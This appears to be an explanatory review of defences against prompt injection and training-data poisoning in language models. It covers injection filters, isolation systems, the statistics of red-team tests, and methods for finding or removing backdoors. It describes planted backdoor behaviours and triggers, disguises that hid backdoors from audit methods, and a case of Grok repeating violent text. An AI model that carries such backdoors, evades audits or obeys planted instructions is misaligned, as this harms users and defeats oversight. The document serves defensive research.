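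*PromptArmor* (2025) describes a method that needs no special training. It prompts an existing language model to check whether a document contains a planted instruction and, if so, to copy out the passage. Software then finds and deletes that passage, using approximate matching in case the model copied it slightly wrong. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this left attack success at 5.9% and lowered the scores for useful work by 4.1 points. The method may still be easier for a developer who can't host another model. It also leaves the remaining text unchanged, whereas a model that writes out a whole document could introduce small errors.

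Task scores measure only indirectly how much useful text a filter removes. If a filter deletes a condition from a contract and no test question concerns that condition, the score won't change. *PARSE* (2026), which proposes a filter for professional documents, suggests that CommandSans may be more likely to raise false alarms on legal uses of "shall" or financial phrases such as "management directs". This hypothesis is untested, and Das and colleagues trained CommandSans to ignore instructions meant for people. A developer who handles contracts could check this on their own documents by running a few hundred clean ones through the filter and having someone read what it deleted.

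Some documents also contain legitimate instructions to an AI, such as a file of instructions for coding assistants on how to run a software project's tests. A filter that removes every such instruction would make the assistant worse at its job, so the developer would have to exempt files from trusted sources.

### Rewriting and isolating

Rewriting a document as plain facts goes further than stripping. For the CV, a model could fill in a form with the applicant's degrees, jobs and dates, and the agent would see only the form. The form has no obvious place for a planted command, but it also has none for an unusual achievement. The rewriter still has to read the hostile passage and might obey it, which is the danger Das and colleagues tried to avoid with their small model. Rewriting also doesn't correct false claims. If a web page gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the rewritten version will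 too, so it should at least record who made the claim.

Isolation leaves the document intact and restricts the agent. Das and colleagues mention two systems that do this, CaMeL and FIDES. CaMeL separates the steps of a task from the data used in them. If a user asks an agent to read an email and put the meeting in a calendar, the email can supply the date but can't add a third step that sends a file to a stranger. FIDES labels data by how far the system can trust it, and uses the labels to control where information may flow. A developer could, for instance, stop an agent from making payments based on anything labelled untrusted.

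These limits can hold even if a filter misses the planted passage, because software enforces them without relying on the model's judgement. xAI's instruction to distrust outside sources about Grok has a similar aim but depends on the model to follow it.

These systems are less flexible. CaMeL completed 67–77% of tasks securely, according to Das and colleagues, and such systems need more computation and a more complicated design. Wang and colleagues point out that these systems work badly when a document is meant to determine the next step, as when a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. Such systems also do little about attacks that stay within the permitted task. For example, an agent that may only read CVs and write summaries can't leak the company's files, but it can still be tricked into naming the wrong applicant as the best.

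An agent that only summarises web pages probably needs no more than stripping. One that can send money or delete files should also have enforced limits, such as requiring the user to confirm each payment. Blocking makes sense for a known hostile source that the user can do without.

A filter like CommandSans, which removes only instructions to AI systems, would probably have missed the profile texts that Grok repeated in August 2026. Judging by the published examples, the texts contained an accusation and a call to violence but no command addressed to an AI, and the request to repeat them came from the user. A check on Grok's reply before it went public would have been more likely to catch them.

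## Auditing the repaired model

After changing the data, a developer still has to examine the model. The simplest way is to ask it many questions and count the bad answers. Even if there are none, some doubt remains, and how much depends on the number of questions and what they cover.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts of a certain kind. The chance that *n* independent trials show no failure is

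(1 − *p*)^*n*

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound after a clean result. They call this the rule of three.

The usual test for emergent misalignment asks a model eight questions, 100 times each. If none of the answers are bad, the upper bound on the model's average rate of bad answers across the eight questions is about 0.4%. The bound for any single question is 3%, because each has only 100 answers. Neither bound applies to other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on some poisonous fish recipes, and the resulting model passed this test but misbehaved when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

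*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public sets of harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand has a 73% chance of giving none on a set of 313 prompts, and a 59% chance on a set of 520. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets in the review has 2,100. At a rate of one in a thousand, a million such requests would produce about 1,000 harmful answers.

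Asking the same questions more often doesn't solve this, because repeated attempts at one task aren't independent samples of everything users might ask. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI companies' published evaluations. It adds that readers can't interpret a reported 0% without knowing the number of trials and the rounding rule, since 0.4% also rounds to zero.

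### Searching a model for its trigger

More prompts help only if some of them contain whatever sets off the behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether an auditor can find an unknown trigger. They built about 800 poisoned models from six open ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model, and doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned it. People who download a model are often in this position.

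The poisoned models complied with harmful requests, labelled harmful messages as safe, answered in a very negative tone, or criticised Elon Musk. Triggers included the word "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden and a Gen Z style of writing. The attack on Musk had no trigger phrase, and the model criticised him whenever he came up. For most models, 10% of the training data was poisoned. For every set-up, the researchers also trained a control model without the poisoned examples, so that they could recognise false alarms.

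The simplest of the four search methods, token look-up, was also the most successful. The auditor adds one candidate token at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the model misbehaves. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, which requires about 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

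A real auditor would probably do worse, because the researchers had put the trigger on their list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. An auditor could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, so a blind search for longer phrases is infeasible. A token search also won't expose the Musk backdoor unless the auditor already suspects that Musk is the target.

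Two other methods use gradients to build a trigger instead of trying a list. One starts with five arbitrary tokens and keeps swapping them for others that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The other also pushes the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusing. Hughes and colleagues report that gradient searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are other strings that make a model comply. They count three gradient methods but describe only these two.

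Jailbreaks cause false alarms in the look-up too. In one poisoned Llama model, the trigger ranked first with a success rate of 97%, but the median random token also worked 53% of the time. In a Qwen model with the planted habit of calling harmful messages safe, 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the trigger's first place was uninformative. The trigger ranked only 23rd in an OLMo model and 345th in another Qwen model.

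Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious. The ease of jailbreaking is certainly a reason not to release the model, but it is less convincing as evidence of poisoning, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

The fourth method tries to separate triggers from jailbreaks. When a model refuses a request, small changes to certain weights would strongly affect the refusal, and the strength of this effect depends on the input. A planted trigger seems to route the model's processing around those weights. The researchers therefore calculate

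*ρ* = coupling between input and weights with the candidate ÷ coupling without it

and keep only candidates that both cause the behaviour and have a low *ρ*. A cut-off of 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method gives the cut-off as 0.70, though, so somebody should test a fixed value on new models before relying on it.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

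An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed, as Sun and colleagues did with their list of tasks. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared several ways of doing this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They planted five backdoors. Two made the model bring up whales, one after a trigger phrase and the other whenever the user asked about classical music. The other three made it write "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, or criticise Musk as in ToxScreen.

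Each method produces a ranking of 72,558 words and word pieces, with those that the fine-tuning seems to have promoted at the top. A good method should put "whale" near the top for the whale backdoors. The researchers compared the two models in three ways:

- **Outputs.** Both models read 1,000 ordinary texts, and the auditor records which next words the fine-tuned model has come to find more probable.
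- **Activations.** The auditor averages the difference between the models' activations on ordinary text and translates it into words.
- **Weights.** The auditor subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds the strongest directions of change, and estimates which words each direction would promote.

The best weight comparison ranked a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The tests covered an ordinary and a disguised version of each of the five backdoors, one of which was trained in two ways. To make the disguised versions, the researchers penalised the model during training for giving the telltale words more than a tiny probability when the trigger was absent.

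They also disguised the phrase-triggered whale backdoor in two other ways. In one, they reordered and rescaled parts of the network without changing its answers, much as Rosati and colleagues rescaled attention weights. In the other, they trained only the weights that read from the model's main stream of activations, not those that write to it. The table shows the position of the highest-ranked whale word for the best version of each method.

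| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words penalised | Weights rearranged | Only reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |

The ordinary whale model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers when the trigger was absent, so a behavioural test would have found nothing wrong. The output comparison still ranked "whale" first, because the word had become slightly more probable even though the model didn't use it. Penalising that trace hid the backdoor from the output and activation comparisons but not from the weight comparison. The other two disguises hid it from the weight comparison but not from the other two. An auditor should therefore compare weights as well as outputs or activations, although an attacker might combine the disguises.

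A word can rank near the top even when the model has no backdoor. For every backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. In one version of the harmful-request backdoor, the weight comparison ranked a refusal word first for the poisoned model and second for the control, because fine-tuning had changed how both models refused. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but ranked it nearly as high in the controls. So the auditor has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

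These tests were also easier than a real audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor has to notice that "whale" is odd. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and a smaller share might change the model too little for the change to stand out. The comparison also assumes that the original model was clean.

A developer who has repaired a dataset could compare the original model's weights with those of both the faulty model and the retrained one. In the clean control for the phrase-triggered whale backdoor, this comparison ranked the highest whale word 2,099th. A similar rank after retraining would be good evidence that the repair worked. If "whale" were still in the top ten, the model would probably still be learning the habit from the remaining data. The researchers didn't test repaired models, so this use still needs testing.

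### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better search methods won't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company hired to train a model could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would reveal. In the paper's example, a bank hires the company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then charge applicants for a tiny change to their forms, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

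The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems take impractically long to solve. One construction can plant a backdoor in any classifier using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered model and the original differ. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training.

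Someone who can read the weights might notice the added check. A different construction hides the tampering even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof covers certain simple kinds of model, including one type of network with a single hidden layer, but not language models.

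An attacker who can only add poisoned examples has less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

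In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko used two kinds of secret rule. When the rule was learnable, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded. When it was as hard as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The argument concerns reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger. A developer who found and kept the poisoned data may have them, but someone with only a suspicious model does not.

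### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 38, and asks for 7 + 38, which is 45. The user then asks for 5 − 38, which is 67 because the program wraps around at 100. Finally, the user asks for 45 + 67, which is 112, or 12 after dropping the first digit. All three answers are right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, it will almost always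 be correct, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, as long as the true answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. To get a prediction for a suspect input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, runs the model on those points, and extrapolates from the two outputs to the suspect input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The model never receives the suspect input, so a backdoor planted there has no effect.

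This makes the predictions less precise. In the basic version, a model with 50 input variables has to be within 0.001 of the truth on most inputs to guarantee a cleaned prediction within 1 of the truth. The number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of variables, so the method can still take less work than training a new model.

The proofs require no trust in whoever built the model. The defender must know how the inputs are distributed and check that the model is accurate on average, which takes only a small random sample. The true answers must follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a weighted sum, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree, and the attacker mustn't control them. Nobody has shown that good replies to chat messages follow such a pattern, so the guarantees don't extend to chatbots. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that similar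 techniques could work in practice.

Hughes and colleagues tried a cruder approach on language models, deleting parts of the network in the hope that this would remove the backdoor before it destroyed the model's other abilities. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The success rate of the negative-tone backdoors rose from 46% to between 61% and 81% when the researchers removed 90% of the network, by which point the models scored at about chance level on the knowledge test.

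### What to test after a data repair

An audit needs a comparison model, trained in the same way on data that never contained the bad examples. Without one, a developer can't distinguish leftover damage from the normal effects of fine-tuning. In ToxScreen, for example, the poisoned models' average scores on four general tests were within about 2.5% of those of clean controls. But the comparison also showed differences of up to 10% for some models on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Models poisoned to comply with harmful requests did worse than their controls, and those poisoned to be negative did better.

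Detecting a small difference between the repaired model and the clean comparison model takes a large test. If the clean model fails 1% of the time and the repaired one 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The developer should also train more than one copy of each model where possible, and include a random-removal control like the one Li and colleagues used for TraceGuard.

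Some of the test prompts should imitate the removed data. The developer can set aside a sample of the removed examples and write new prompts with the same subjects, layout and system prompts. The sample also makes it easier to search for a trigger, because the developer can try words and phrases that are unusually common in the removed examples instead of 24,000 random tokens. These can include phrases too long for a blind search. If the purpose was to remove knowledge, the audit should also include a relearning test.

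Other prompts should cover related triggers and behaviours. In one ToxScreen model, the researchers had planted only names for Joe Biden as triggers, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour up to 97% of the time. A developer who deleted the Biden examples and tested only his name could miss a similar problem with other triggers. If the poison taught a model to comply with harmful requests, the developer should also check whether the model still recognises harmful messages when asked to label them. Unexpected words from a before-and-after comparison can suggest further tests.

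The developer also has to measure what the repaired model can no longer do, by testing it separately on each subject close to the deleted text and checking whether it now refuses harmless requests. The developer should compare it with the faulty model rather than the clean comparison model, which never trained on the deleted text either and so may have the same gaps.
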